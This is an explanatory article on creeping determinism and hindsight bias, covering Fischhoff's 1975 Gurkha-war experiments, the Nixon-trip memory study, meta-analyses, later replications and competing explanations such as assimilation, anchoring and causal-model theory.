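# Creeping determinism: how knowing an outcome makes it seem to have been inevitable, and earlier than it was

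## What creeping determinism and hindsight bias mean

Creeping determinism is the tendency to see an outcome as having been more or less inevitable once one knows about it. It is part of a wider error called hindsight bias. People who know how something turned out tend to judge that it was more likely or easier to predict beforehand than people without that knowledge do, and the difference is larger than the knowledge justifies. Baruch Fischhoff named creeping determinism in 1975, in his doctoral work at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. By 2012, Roese and Vohs, in *Hindsight Bias*, put the literature at more than 800 scholarly papers.

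One of their examples is a malpractice suit. A doctor examines a patient's X-ray and finds no tumour. A later X-ray shows an obvious one. In court, an expert witness who has seen the later X-ray argues that the doctor should have spotted the tumour in the earlier one, although that X-ray looks normal to the unaided eye.

The witness has outcome knowledge, meaning that he knows how things turned out when he judges what came before. The doctor had none. A foresight judgment is a probability given without outcome knowledge, and a hindsight judgment is a probability given for the same earlier moment with that knowledge. Suppose the doctor, on the day, would have put the chance of a tumour at 5 per cent, and the witness now says that the earlier picture alone made it 40 per cent. Hindsight bias is the unjustified part of that 35-point difference. Some of the difference may be justified, since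 the witness may have learned something true from the later picture about how early tumours look. For Roese and Vohs, the distinction depends on what people use the knowledge for. A physician treating the patient today should use the later X-ray, but a court should not use it to decide what the doctor could have known.

Foresight judgments can be about past events. Someone who reads about a colonial campaign of 1814 without knowing who won is in the same position as someone watching a war begin, so psychologists can study the effect with old and obscure events.

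### Where the term came from

The idea started with a complaint by Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, that clinicians overestimate how well they could have foreseen the outcome of a case. According to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, Meehl had no name for the habit and was merely irritated by it. Fischhoff came across his paper in a seminar a few years later and wondered whether the habit was a general bias of human judgment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who were then developing the study of such biases, had not yet found.

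Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper, quotes the historian Georges Florovsky, who thought that the method of retrospection itself leads towards determinism. Florovsky wrote that when we look back, we think we see a logic that drove events along a single path, and we conclude that things "really could not have happened otherwise". Fischhoff proposed the term "creeping determinism" for this tendency and contrasted it with philosophical determinism, which he described as the conscious belief that whatever happens has to happen.

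A philosophical determinist holds a view about all events, including those whose outcome he does not know, and he can state and defend it. The view does not help him forecast. He may believe that prior causes have already settled the next election and still give the challenger a 30 per cent chance, because he does not know what those causes will produce. Creeping determinism applies only to outcomes that a person has heard about, and the person usually does not notice that his judgment has shifted. It is also a matter of degree. Very few of the people in Fischhoff's experiments who had learned an outcome called it certain; they mostly just thought it more likely than other people did.

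Some writers use "creeping determinism" and "hindsight bias" as synonyms. Many also speak of the "knew-it-all-along effect", a phrase close to one that Fischhoff and Beyth used early on for an attitude that makes past events seem less surprising than they were. Fischhoff tied creeping determinism to how inevitable an outcome looks. That sense is worth keeping because later research suggests that hindsight bias has several parts, which do not always occur together.

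### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs distinguish three components of hindsight bias. The first is memory distortion, or misremembering what one said or thought earlier ("I said it would happen"). For example, a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60 per cent chance in August 2008 might recall in November having said 80. The second is inevitability, which is how bound to happen the outcome seems to have been, whether or not anyone could have known it ("It had to happen"). The third is foreseeability, which Roese and Vohs confine to a person's beliefs about his own ability to predict the outcome ("I knew it would happen"). But the same question arises about other people, such as the doctor in court, so in the broader sense foreseeability is how far people at the time seem to have been able to predict the outcome.

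Psychologists measure the components with different questions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, Groß and Bayen (2021) had 91 people listen to short stories about everyday topics such as health, travel and romance, and stopped each story before its end. The listeners rated inevitability by how far they agreed that the outcome was "essentially determined" under the given circumstances, and foreseeability by how far they agreed with the statement "I know how the situation will turn out". They also marked how badly or well they expected things to go on a scale from 0 to 100. After hearing the ending, they rated the same statements in the past tense and tried to recall their mark. A rise in the ratings shows a hindsight effect on inevitability or foreseeability, and a recalled mark closer to the actual ending than the original mark shows memory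 distortion.

Inevitability and foreseeability are different, though they are easy to confuse because an outcome that had to happen sounds like one that somebody should have seen coming. If a bridge cable rusts through inside its casing, where no inspector can look, the collapse is inevitable but nobody could have foreseen it. An outcome can also be foreseeable without being inevitable. When a strong favourite wins a tennis match, most spectators foresaw the result, but a twisted ankle in the first set would have changed it.

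People do judge inevitability and foreseeability separately when they look back on real events. In April 2003 Leipzig won the national contest to become Germany's candidate for the 2012 Summer Olympics. DW's *Leipzig* (2003) described the city as a David among rivals that included London, Paris and New York. Leipzig then failed to reach the final round. Blank and Nestler (2006), in *Perceiving events as both inevitable and unforeseeable in hindsight*, questioned 101 people over the internet about the failed bid. Those who took the failure personally, because they had favoured the bid and committed themselves to it, tended to see it as both inevitable and unforeseeable. The study was small and covered only one event, but this combination is what one would expect from disappointed supporters.

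*Hindsight Bias and COVID-19* (2022) reports two experiments on the pandemic. Participants showed hindsight bias both when they recalled their earlier estimates and when they made hypothetical ones, but they rated the pandemic as unforeseeable and avoidable. Those ratings generally did not change between the two times researchers asked for them, so anyone who measured only the ratings would have concluded that the participants had no hindsight bias.

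Researchers have not settled how the components are related. Roese and Vohs arrange them as levels, with memory distortion at the bottom and foreseeability at the top. They suggest that each level includes the ones beneath it, so someone who believes they knew Obama would win will also tend to think that Obama had to win. They admit that the evidence for this arrangement is sparse. Blank, Nestler and colleagues (2008), in *How many hindsight biases are there?*, had proposed that the components are separable and partly independent. In their studies of political elections, memory distortion and impressions of foreseeability were essentially uncorrelated and sometimes even moved in opposite directions, which is hard to reconcile with a strict arrangement of levels. A finding about one component therefore may not apply to another.

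### The two standard designs

Most experiments on hindsight bias use one of two designs, which Roese and Vohs illustrate with a football match. In the memory design, the same person answers twice. A fan estimates before the match how likely the home team is to win, and after it has won, the researcher asks the fan to recall the estimate. If the fan wrote down 55 per cent and now recalls 70, the bias is 15 percentage points. Fischhoff and Beyth used this design for President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. They asked people beforehand how likely certain events were, such as Nixon meeting Chairman Mao, and asked them weeks or months later to remember their answers. The design also works with facts. People guess how many letters the Arabic alphabet has, learn that it has 28, and then try to recall their guess.

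In the hypothetical design, researchers compare separate groups. Everyone watches the match, but only one group sees the end. The other group estimates the home team's chances. The group that saw the end makes the same estimate while trying to disregard the result, and the difference between the two averages measures the bias. This design descends from Fischhoff's paper, although his instructions varied. Some of his participants who knew the outcome judged how probable it had been in light of a short text, others had to answer as they would have without knowing it, and others had to guess what fellow students who hadn't been told the outcome had answered. He also gave different groups different endings to the same text and presented each ending as true. If every group finds its own ending more likely, it cannot be because the text really did point to what happened.

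The designs have different weaknesses. The memory design has a correct answer, the number the person originally gave, so errors are easy to identify. Fischhoff and Beyth saw the value of this, because for a unique event one can rarely calculate how much a report of the outcome should raise its probability. That would require a model of the process that produced the outcome. But a fan who remembers his 55 per cent exactly will show no bias, however inevitable the victory now seems to him. The hypothetical design can detect that change in outlook, but only in groups. If one person who knew the ending says 70 per cent, his answer can't be called wrong, because nobody knows what he would have said without that knowledge.

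The bias appears well outside sport and politics. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) lists experiments with general-knowledge questions, event outcomes, and judgments of sight, hearing and taste.

### Errors that resemble it

Outcome bias is the error of rating a decision by its result. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes it from hindsight bias, in which people who learn an outcome revise how likely they think it was, rather than how good they think the decision was. In a 1988 experiment, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told people a surgeon's odds of success in advance, and those who read that the patient had died still thought worse of the decision to operate.

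The curse of knowledge is the difficulty people have in ignoring what they know when they judge what others know. For example, a person who taps out a familiar song on a table expects listeners to recognise it far more often than they do. Hindsight bias can count as a special case, in which people who know an outcome judge what they themselves knew before it.

The historian's fallacy, which the American historian David Hackett Fischer named in 1970, is the assumption that past decision makers had the same information and the same view of events as the people who now analyse them. The fallacy is a fault in an argument that a careful reader can point to in the text, whereas hindsight bias is a shift in judgment that can affect even a historian who carefully avoids the fallacy.

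### Points of no return, and two kinds of date

Accounts of past events also give dates for when a war became unavoidable, when a firm could no longer be saved, or, if it ever happens, when humans lost control of AI. These claims conflate several things.

The point of no return is the moment after which no available action could have prevented the outcome. It is a fact about the event, even if nobody ever works it out. The inevitability date and the recognition date are both judgments. The inevitability date is the earliest date at which a given judge puts the outcome's probability at or above a stated threshold, such as 90 per cent. It depends on the judge and the threshold, so saying that something "was inevitable by June" means little unless the threshold is given. The recognition date is the earliest date at which a judge thinks observers could have told what was happening.

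The three dates can be months apart, as an invented case shows. In March a restaurant owner signs a long lease at a rent his takings will not cover. He can withdraw until the end of May, but he is stubborn and does not. In September his half-year accounts show the losses, and in December the restaurant closes. Looking back, a friend who knows how stubborn he is may put the chance of closure at 90 per cent from March onwards, which makes March her inevitability date. The point of no return was the end of May, when he could no longer withdraw. Her recognition date is September, when anyone could first have told from the accounts that the restaurant would close.

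The order can be reversed. Doctors may recognise an infection on Monday, when antibiotics would very probably still cure it, while the patient's death may become likely only on Thursday, after the drugs have failed. The inevitability date depends on the state of the causes, as the judge sees it, and the recognition date depends on what evidence of those causes people could get at the time. A Leipzig supporter who thinks that the bid was doomed from the start and that nobody could have known would give a very early inevitability date and a very late recognition date.

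Knowing an outcome can distort people's judgment of when it became clear, as well as how probable it was. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe experiments in which a blurred picture of an object or a person gradually became clear. Once participants knew what the picture showed, they believed they had been able to make it out much earlier than they or other people really had.

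## The 1975 experiments and later attempts to repeat them

Fischhoff ran his experiments with four short texts about real events that his students were unlikely to have heard of. One, taken from E. L. Woodward's history *The Age of Reform*, describes the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in November 1814. The Gurkhas had been raiding the northern frontier of Bengal, and Hastings, the governor-general of India, decided to stop them for good. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the mountains suited their tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains, where the enemy ran away from a determined attack, and in Nepal they had trouble even finding the enemy. The passage ends after a series of minor British defeats and leaves out who won.

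The other texts described a near-riot in Atlanta in July 1967 and the cases of two therapy patients, "Mrs Dewar" and "George". Each text came with four possible outcomes. For the war these were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate without a peace settlement and a stalemate with one.

### Experiment 1: what an ending does to the odds

Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as what had really happened. The British did in fact win, so three of these groups read a false ending. All the students then gave a probability for each outcome in the light of the passage, with the four adding up to 100 per cent. These are the averages, in per cent, for English-speaking students at the Hebrew University, with 20 people in each group:

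| Ending the group read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace | Stalemate, peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 12.3 |
| British victory | **57.2** | 14.3 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3 | **38.4** | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Stalemate, no peace | 25.7 | 17.0 | **48.0** | 9.9 |
| Stalemate, peace | 33.0 | 15.8 | 24.3 | **27.0** |

Every figure in bold is higher than the one at the top of its column. Students who had read that the British won put the chance of a British victory at 57.2 per cent, while students who had read no ending put it at 33.8 per cent. The effect was limited, since students who had read about a negotiated stalemate still thought a British victory had been more likely.

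Fischhoff also converted the averages into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a British victory, the students without an ending gave odds of 33.8 to 66.2, or 0.51. Those who had read about the victory gave 57.2 to 42.8, or 1.34. The extra sentence multiplied the odds by about 2.6. Across all the outcomes he reported to his groups, the multiplier ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and averaged 1.96. He described this as roughly a doubling of the perceived likelihood, but it is a doubling of the odds. Doubling the odds of an outcome judged 33.8 per cent likely raises its likelihood to about 50 per cent.

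The multiplier tended to be larger for outcomes that the uninformed students had thought unlikely. Chance may explain part of this pattern. With about 20 people in a group, the uninformed average will sometimes be too low by accident, which makes both the outcome look unlikely and the rise look large.

The full experiment had six runs and about 370 students. Fischhoff used the war and the Atlanta text twice each and the two therapy cases once each. Each run had four endings, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students who had read an ending rated it as more likely than the uninformed students did, and 22 of the differences were individually statistically significant. The differences averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. They appeared among English and Hebrew speakers, among students with and without training in statistics, and for both true and false endings.

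The British victory, with its rise of 23.4 points, is the largest of the 24 results, so anyone who knows only that example will expect too large an effect. Fischhoff printed the averages for four of the six runs and described the other two as similar. The 16 rises in the printed runs average 13.5 points. The average across all 24 is 10.8, so the eight rises in the other two runs must average about 5.4, less than half as much as in the printed runs.

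The students rarely thought that any outcome had been inevitable. No uninformed student put any outcome at 100 per cent, and only 2.1 per cent of the informed students did so for the ending they had read. Slightly over 70 per cent of the informed students rated that ending as more probable than the uninformed students did on average. The informed students were also slightly more likely to rule out the alternatives, giving a probability of zero to 11.5 per cent of the outcomes they hadn't read about, compared with 8.0 per cent among the uninformed.

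The endings also changed which facts in the passage the students considered important.

Some of the rise in Experiment 1 may be justified, since Fischhoff had not asked the students to ignore the ending. His next two experiments tested whether people could tell how much knowing the ending had affected their judgments.

### Experiments 2 and 3: trying to disregard the ending

In Experiment 2, 80 students from an introductory statistics class at the University of the Negev read all four texts, each with an ending. Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they had not known what happened. If they had succeeded, their averages would have matched those of the uninformed students in Experiment 1. Instead, they gave the ending a higher probability than the uninformed students had in 13 of 16 cases, and the average rise was 9.2 points. This was slightly less than the 10.8 points in Experiment 1, but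 the difference was not significant, so the instruction helped little if at all.

The war passage, Fischhoff's best-known text, contributed little to this result, and Experiment 2 would have found almost nothing if he had used it alone. Students who tried to ignore a British victory put its chance at 29.8 per cent, compared with 29.4 per cent among the uninformed students. For a Gurkha victory and for a stalemate without peace, the informed students gave slightly lower figures than the uninformed. Only the stalemate with a peace settlement showed a clear rise, from 12.4 to 21.2 per cent. Fischhoff could see no reason for the weak result other than sampling error, which is plausible with groups of 15 to 20 people.

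Another weakness of the comparison is that Fischhoff reused the uninformed groups from Experiment 1, and for the Atlanta text and the case of George those students came from a different university. But a difference between the two student bodies could not easily have produced his result. The four probabilities have to add up to 100, so if Negev students had been more inclined to expect a riot, they would have rated the peaceful outcomes lower. Instead, each informed group usually gave the ending it had read a higher probability than the uninformed group did.

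In Experiment 3, Fischhoff told 94 students in an intermediate statistics class that students at other Israeli universities had already judged the same texts without knowing the endings, and he asked them to guess what those students had answered. Some of the 94 were given an ending, and the rest served as the experiment's own uninformed group. In 14 of 16 cases, those given an ending guessed a higher probability for it than those without one, by 8.7 points on average. This time the effect appeared in the war passage. Students who had read about a British victory guessed that the others had given it 39.4 per cent, while students who had read no ending guessed 26.4.

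Their guesses about other people were close to the answers students in the first two experiments had given for themselves. Fischhoff inferred that people work out what others thought by asking what they would have thought themselves, and knowing the outcome influences their answer. Experiment 3 is also the closest of the three to the expert witness's position in the malpractice suit.

### Nixon's trips: misremembering one's own forecast

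All three experiments compare groups. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, instead used the memory design for President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. They listed fifteen possible outcomes for each trip, such as the United States setting up a permanent mission in Beijing, or the Soviet police arresting a group of Jews who tried to speak to Nixon. The students gave a probability for each outcome and did not know that anyone would ask about their answers later.

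Between two weeks and about eight months later, Fischhoff and Beyth asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. Students who could not remember a figure were to write down the one they would have given at the time, so the answers are a mixture of memory and reconstruction. The students then marked which of the events they thought had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth called this question a fortuitous addition, because the students often disagreed with one another and with the press about what had happened. Without it, the researchers would sometimes have looked for the effect of an outcome that the student did not think had happened.

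About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. Only about 57 per cent mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they really had to events they believed had not happened, a result that could easily be chance. In one class the effect was reversed, and about 60 per cent of the students remembered giving these non-events higher probabilities than they really had. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that a report that something did not happen makes less of an impression than a report that something did. They added that commentators had expected the trips to achieve more than they did, so people may have remembered being surprised by what had not happened.

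The size of the distortion is clearest for events that students had first given a 50 per cent chance. According to the lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data, students typically remembered giving a figure of about 72 per cent if they believed the event had happened and about 38 per cent if they believed it hadn't. These lines are rough, since some of the points used to fit them are based on five or fewer judgments.

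Delay seemed to make the bias more common. For events that people believed had happened, 67 per cent of the students showed it after two weeks and 84 per cent after three months or more, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, a research body within the CIA, repeats the 84 per cent figure in its account of the study, but that figure covers only the longer gaps and events that people believed had happened. Only about half of the students were in class for the second questionnaire. Fischhoff and Beyth posted it to the others, not all of whom replied, and the main results come from fewer than 120 people.

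These errors made the trips seem less surprising. By the students' own account, 10 per cent of the things they had given no chance did happen, as did 16 per cent of those they had given a 5 per cent chance. Going by the probabilities they remembered, hardly anything unlikely had happened. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the original paper, Fischhoff warns that, in the extreme, people who see no surprises in the past could face many in the future. Someone who believes he saw most things coming has little reason to forecast differently next time.

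### How large the effect is

Two teams later combined the published experiments in meta-analyses, which average results across many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and giving a higher estimate, which means that outcome knowledge accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a d of 0.39, with a margin of error from 0.36 to 0.42. Here d is the difference between the average answers of people who knew the outcome and people who didn't, divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The two results are similar, because a correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35 if the groups are of equal size.

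Suppose two people are picked at random, one who knows how an event turned out and one who does not. Without hindsight bias, the first would give the higher estimate 50 times in 100. With a d of 0.39 and estimates that follow a bell curve, the first does so about 61 times in 100. The bias is therefore real on average but hard to spot in any one person, because people's estimates differ for many other reasons.

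A small shift in a probability need not change what anyone does. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated how many people might decide differently because of the bias. Their lowest estimate was zero, and their highest was between 7 and 27 per cent, depending on how familiar people were with the task and what kind of outcome information they received. They concluded that the bias may be less worrying than the literature had assumed, but they also discussed situations where such a small effect could matter to practitioners. A malpractice suit could be one, since the question there is whether a risk was above some limit, and a few percentage points can decide that.

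Both meta-analyses found a larger effect for almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river, than for real events and case histories. The overall average therefore probably exaggerates the bias in judgments about wars, elections or accidents. Guilbault and colleagues also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones, which is another reason to be cautious about the average, since the events people argue about afterwards are seldom neutral.

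Of the 95 studies in the later meta-analysis, 83 were published. If journals preferred experiments that found the bias, the true average effect is lower than 0.39. A meta-analysis cannot fully correct for studies that nobody sent to a journal, so new experiments with plans fixed in advance are useful.

### Repeating Fischhoff's experiment

The first close replication of the 1975 study to appear in print came more than four decades later. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) reran Experiment 2, in which people try to answer as if they did not know the ending. They called their version a very close replication, and it had 890 participants, compared with Fischhoff's 80. They found the bias, with an average d of 0.60, well above the meta-analytic figure even though the materials were case histories. By the same calculation as before, a person who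 had read the ending would give it a higher estimate than a person who had not about 66 times in 100.

The same team also repeated an experiment from *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977). People who have learned the first result of a scientific study judge how likely the result is to come up again, so the bias concerns a forecast instead of the past. With 608 participants, Chen and colleagues found an effect size of d = 0.40.

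Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025) got a different result in Brazil. Their preprint, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, describes a direct replication of Experiment 2 with 431 people. They also measured depressive symptoms, because earlier work had linked these to hindsight bias when people recall their own forecasts of emotionally relevant events. They found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who did not, and no link with depressive symptoms. When they pooled all the comparisons in an exploratory analysis, they got a d of 0.12. They concluded that Fischhoff's experiment does not replicate well.

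The pooled figure of 0.12 is hard to interpret because one of the numbers in the preprint's abstract may be a misprint. The abstract gives the margin of error as 0.07 to 0.37. The estimate normally falls near the middle of such a range, but 0.12 is close to the bottom. If a minus sign is missing before 0.07, the range includes zero, so the result would be compatible with no hindsight bias. As printed, the result is a small hindsight bias.

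The Brazilian sample was large enough to find an effect like the one Chen and colleagues reported. If the researchers split participants evenly among one uninformed group and four informed ones, as in Fischhoff's design, each group had about 86 people. A single comparison between two such groups would detect a d of 0.60 more than 90% of the time, but a d of 0.39 only about 70% of the time, and less often if corrected for multiple comparisons. The study is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as 0.60 among its participants, but weaker evidence against the smaller effect in the meta-analyses.

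With 20 people in each group, as in the original experiments, a d of 0.39 would reach significance only about one time in four. Yet 22 of Fischhoff's 24 results were significant, which suggests that the effect in his classrooms was considerably larger than the later average, unless he was very lucky.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, as a failure. Pinto's study also combined Fischhoff's task with depressive symptoms. By the atlas's count, the 1975 study has one successful replication and two failed ones, but the two failures may not be independent. The atlas's quotation of Pinto's main finding matches a sentence in the abstract by Seda and colleagues almost word for word. Seda and colleagues also write that Fischhoff's study had only one published replication, so they did not count Pinto's work as published. The two records could describe one project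 at two stages, or two samples from the same research group. Until someone settles this, it is safer to count them as one failure.

That leaves two large studies that disagree. Their average d, weighted by sample size, is about 0.44, near the meta-analytic figure, but this does not explain why one team found a clear bias and the other found almost none. Translation could have contributed, and so could the way participants interpreted the instruction to ignore what they knew. Fischhoff's own Experiment 2 shows that a text can produce a large effect in one class and hardly any in another.

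### Elections and the pandemic

Researchers can invent endings for texts about forgotten wars, but readers have no stake in the result. Real events are harder to control, and people's hopes can influence how they judge them. After Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, for example, Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Republicans showed more hindsight bias than Democrats for Biden's win*). Similarly, disappointed supporters of Leipzig's Olympic bid tended to see its failure as inevitable.

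In *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, people in Canada and the United States estimated in the summer of 2020 how many COVID-19 cases and deaths six countries would have after two months and after a year. Eight to ten weeks later, 175 of them saw the current figures and tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as closer to the current figures than they had been, with an effect size of 0.60. In a second experiment, new participants saw the current figures and guessed what a peer would have estimated two months earlier. Their guesses were also biased toward the current figures, with a d of 0.47.

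A programming error weakens the first of these results. The researchers had planned to show each person the current figures for only half of the questions and use the other half for comparison, but the program showed the figures for every question. There is therefore no way to tell how much of the shift came from seeing the figures and how much from ordinary forgetting. People who have forgotten a wild guess may well replace it with a more sensible number, whether or not they have seen the answer.

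In the first experiment, people also rated the pandemic as slightly more foreseeable the second time (−1.04, up from −1.21, on a scale from −3.5 to 3.5), and their ratings of inevitability did not change. But the pandemic had already been under way for months when they gave their first ratings. Nobody in the study had judged beforehand whether there would be a pandemic, so the study could not have detected a change of mind in the spring of 2020.

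In the second experiment, the earlier and later groups did not differ in how foreseeable they rated the pandemic. Americans in the later group rated it as more inevitable than Americans in the earlier group did (d = 0.44), but Canadians showed no such difference.

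## Why a known outcome comes to seem inevitable

Students who had learned of the British victory gave it a higher probability than students who had not. The informed students must have read the passage differently, drawn on something outside it, or estimated the probability without weighing the facts at all. Explanations of hindsight bias differ mainly over which of these happens.

### Refitting the evidence

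Fischhoff thought that people assimilate an outcome as soon as they hear it, fitting it into what they already know about the event. As they try to make a coherent whole of everything they have read, some facts come to seem more important and others less. When they then judge how likely the outcome was, they consult this altered picture, which the outcome matches well.

He had some evidence for this, because he had asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage was in determining the outcome. These are some of the average ratings from a run with 80 Hebrew-speaking students, in five groups of about 16:

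| Fact in the passage | No ending | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| It was hard even to find the enemy in the mountains | 4.39 | 5.72 | 3.72 |
| The campaign began in November 1814 and was not glorious | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |
| The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |

Fischhoff singled out the officers' caution. Students who had read that the British won thought it important, presumably because the early defeats now looked like lessons that had led to the victory. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won had no later British success to explain, and they rated the caution slightly less important than did students who hadn't been told the outcome.

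Other rows are harder to explain. The small size of the Gurkha force is an obvious reason for a British victory, yet students who had read about that victory thought it mattered less than students who weren't told the outcome did. The difficulty of finding the enemy should have helped the Gurkhas, but students gave it the most weight when they believed the Gurkhas had lost. A single row proves little, because one could invent an explanation for these numbers or for the opposite ones. The overall pattern of ratings is better evidence. In all six runs of Experiment 1, it depended on the ending by more than chance would explain. The same was true in Experiment 2, where the students were trying to ignore the ending.

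Fischhoff also checked whether the students who tried to ignore an ending changed their ratings in the same direction as those who did not try. In 128 of 184 cases, both groups were above the uninformed students or both were below them. That is only slightly more than the roughly 120 matches that chance alone would produce. He compared both groups with the same uninformed students, so if the three ratings differed only by chance, the uninformed one would be the highest or the lowest two times in three, and the other two would then be on the same side of it.

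Later experiments examined people's own thoughts and memories instead of asking them to rate a list of facts. Roese and Vohs describe one by Louie in which people learned that a company's stock had gone up or down, and most of their thoughts then fitted the outcome they had heard. In another, by Carli, people read about a romantic encounter, and some also read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who knew about the rape misremembered details of the encounter in ways that fitted it, while the others remembered something closer to an ordinary date. Knowing an outcome can therefore change what people believe the facts were, as well as how much weight they give them.

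In Fischhoff's view, assimilation is so natural and effortless that people do not notice it, which would explain why telling them to disregard the ending helps so little. Later work suggests that it does take some effort. In an experiment by Nestler, Blank and von Collani, people who had to keep a two-digit number in mind during the task showed hindsight bias, whereas those who had to remember an eight-digit number did not. But Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, point out that people in such experiments had the extra task both when they learned the answer and when they tried to recall their own, so either step could require the effort. They also report that the bias disappears when researchers discredit the answer they gave participants. Apparently people can disregard an outcome if they have a reason to think it false, but not merely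 because someone asks them to.

### Starting from certainty and adjusting

Fischhoff offered another explanation, in which people need not reinterpret the evidence. A student asked how likely the British victory had been may start from 100 per cent, since it did happen, and then look for reasons to go lower. People who adjust from a starting figure, or anchor, usually stop too soon. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses that the Eiffel Tower is 100 metres high, learns that it is 324, and later tries to work out what they guessed. The person might start from 324, adjust downwards and stop at 200.

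If people adjust down from 100 by a fixed share of the distance, outcomes that had seemed unlikely should rise by more percentage points, because they were further from 100. Fischhoff's printed averages do not show this. The five outcomes that uninformed students thought least likely rose by an average of 12.2 points, and the six they thought most likely rose by 14.9. But the groups were small, and people may not adjust by a fixed share. They may instead stop at the first figure that seems plausible, which would depend on how they see the evidence. If so, anchoring is no longer a real alternative to assimilation.

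Yopchick and Kim tested this more directly in an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues describe. People read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi and estimated how likely each side's victory would seem to someone who did not know the result. Some learned that the Hutu had won and had better-disciplined troops, and they showed hindsight bias. Others learned that the Hutu had won and had started the battle by marching west, which does not explain the victory, and they showed no bias. When people learned that the Tutsi had won despite the Hutu's better discipline, the bias reversed, and they thought an uninformed person would have expected the Hutu to win.

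Anchoring alone can't explain these differences, because the anchor of 100 per cent was the same every time. One weakness of the experiment is that, by Bernstein and colleagues' description, the comparison group learned neither the result nor the extra fact. Better discipline is a good reason to expect a Hutu victory even without knowing who won, so that fact could have produced some of the bias and some of the reversal by itself. But it can't explain why people who learned only about the march west showed no bias, even though they also knew the result.

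Anchoring is a more convincing explanation of the bias for numerical facts, where there is little for people to make sense of. Schwarz and Stahlberg told some people that their original answers had been close to the correct ones and told others that theirs had been too high or too low. When they tried to reconstruct their answers, those who believed they had been close moved further towards the correct ones. They seem to have used the correct answer as a clue to their own, which is reasonable if one has forgotten the original and believes it was nearly right. Almanac questions may therefore produce a larger average bias than real events partly because they involve a different process.

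### Reasoning backwards and finding a cause

Someone who solves a maze from the exit back to the entrance may never notice the places where a person starting at the entrance would get lost. Fischhoff suggested that people do something similar with events when they start from the outcome and trace a path back to the situation before it. In November 1814, the Nepal campaign could have gone many ways. The officers might have learned nothing from their defeats, run out of supplies, or asked for peace. But a reader who works back from the British victory finds that the officers grew more cautious because they had been defeated, and that they had been defeated because they did not know how to fight in mountains. Each step leads back to an earlier one, so the reader never has to consider how the campaign could have failed.

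This account predicts that the alternatives will fade, and Fischhoff's informed students did rule them out slightly more often. But assimilation predicts this too, since a person who has fitted everything to one ending will find it hard to imagine another. The 1975 experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because Fischhoff recorded the students' answers but not the order in which they thought about the events.

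Causal-model theory, which Hartmut Blank and Steffen Nestler proposed in 2007, describes the search for causes in more detail. A person who is surprised by an outcome looks among the earlier events for something that could have caused it. Evidence for a causal link comes to mind more easily than evidence against it, and once the person has found a link, the outcome seems to follow from what came before. The link doesn't have to be real. Someone may blame a restaurant's closing on its high rent, even if half the restaurants on the street pay the same rent and are still open.

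The theory predicts more bias where a cause is easy to find, and Roese and Vohs cite several experiments in which outcomes with a straightforward explanation produced more bias than ambiguous ones. They attribute this partly to an asymmetry that the psychologist Robyn Dawes described. People looking ahead can see that one cause may have many effects and one effect many causes, but when they look back, they concentrate on the outcome that occurred and look for what led to it. They forget that the same causes could have led to other outcomes, and they give little weight to chance.

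Thinking about how things might have gone differently can make an outcome seem more inevitable. A tennis fan who only imagines that the losing player won is reminded that the match could have gone either way. But if he thinks she would have won if she had trained harder, he has found an explanation for her defeat. Since she didn't train harder, the defeat now looks like the natural result. This is a risk for debiasing methods that ask people to imagine other outcomes.

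Causal-model theory is about inevitability. It is less useful for explaining why someone misremembers a guess about the height of a tower, which theories of memory explain better. In one of these, the original answer and the correct answer are both in memory, and the bias depends on which is stronger. In line with this, people showed more bias after they had received the correct answer three times instead of once, and less when they tried to recall their own answer a week after learning the correct one instead of immediately. Fischhoff and Beyth had found that delay seemed to make the bias more common, but they measured the delay from the original forecast. This gave the students' own answers longer to fade, so the two results are compatible.

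### When an explanation comes easily

When an explanation for an outcome comes to mind quickly, people may also take the feeling of ease as a sign that the outcome was easy to predict. Psychologists call this ease fluency.

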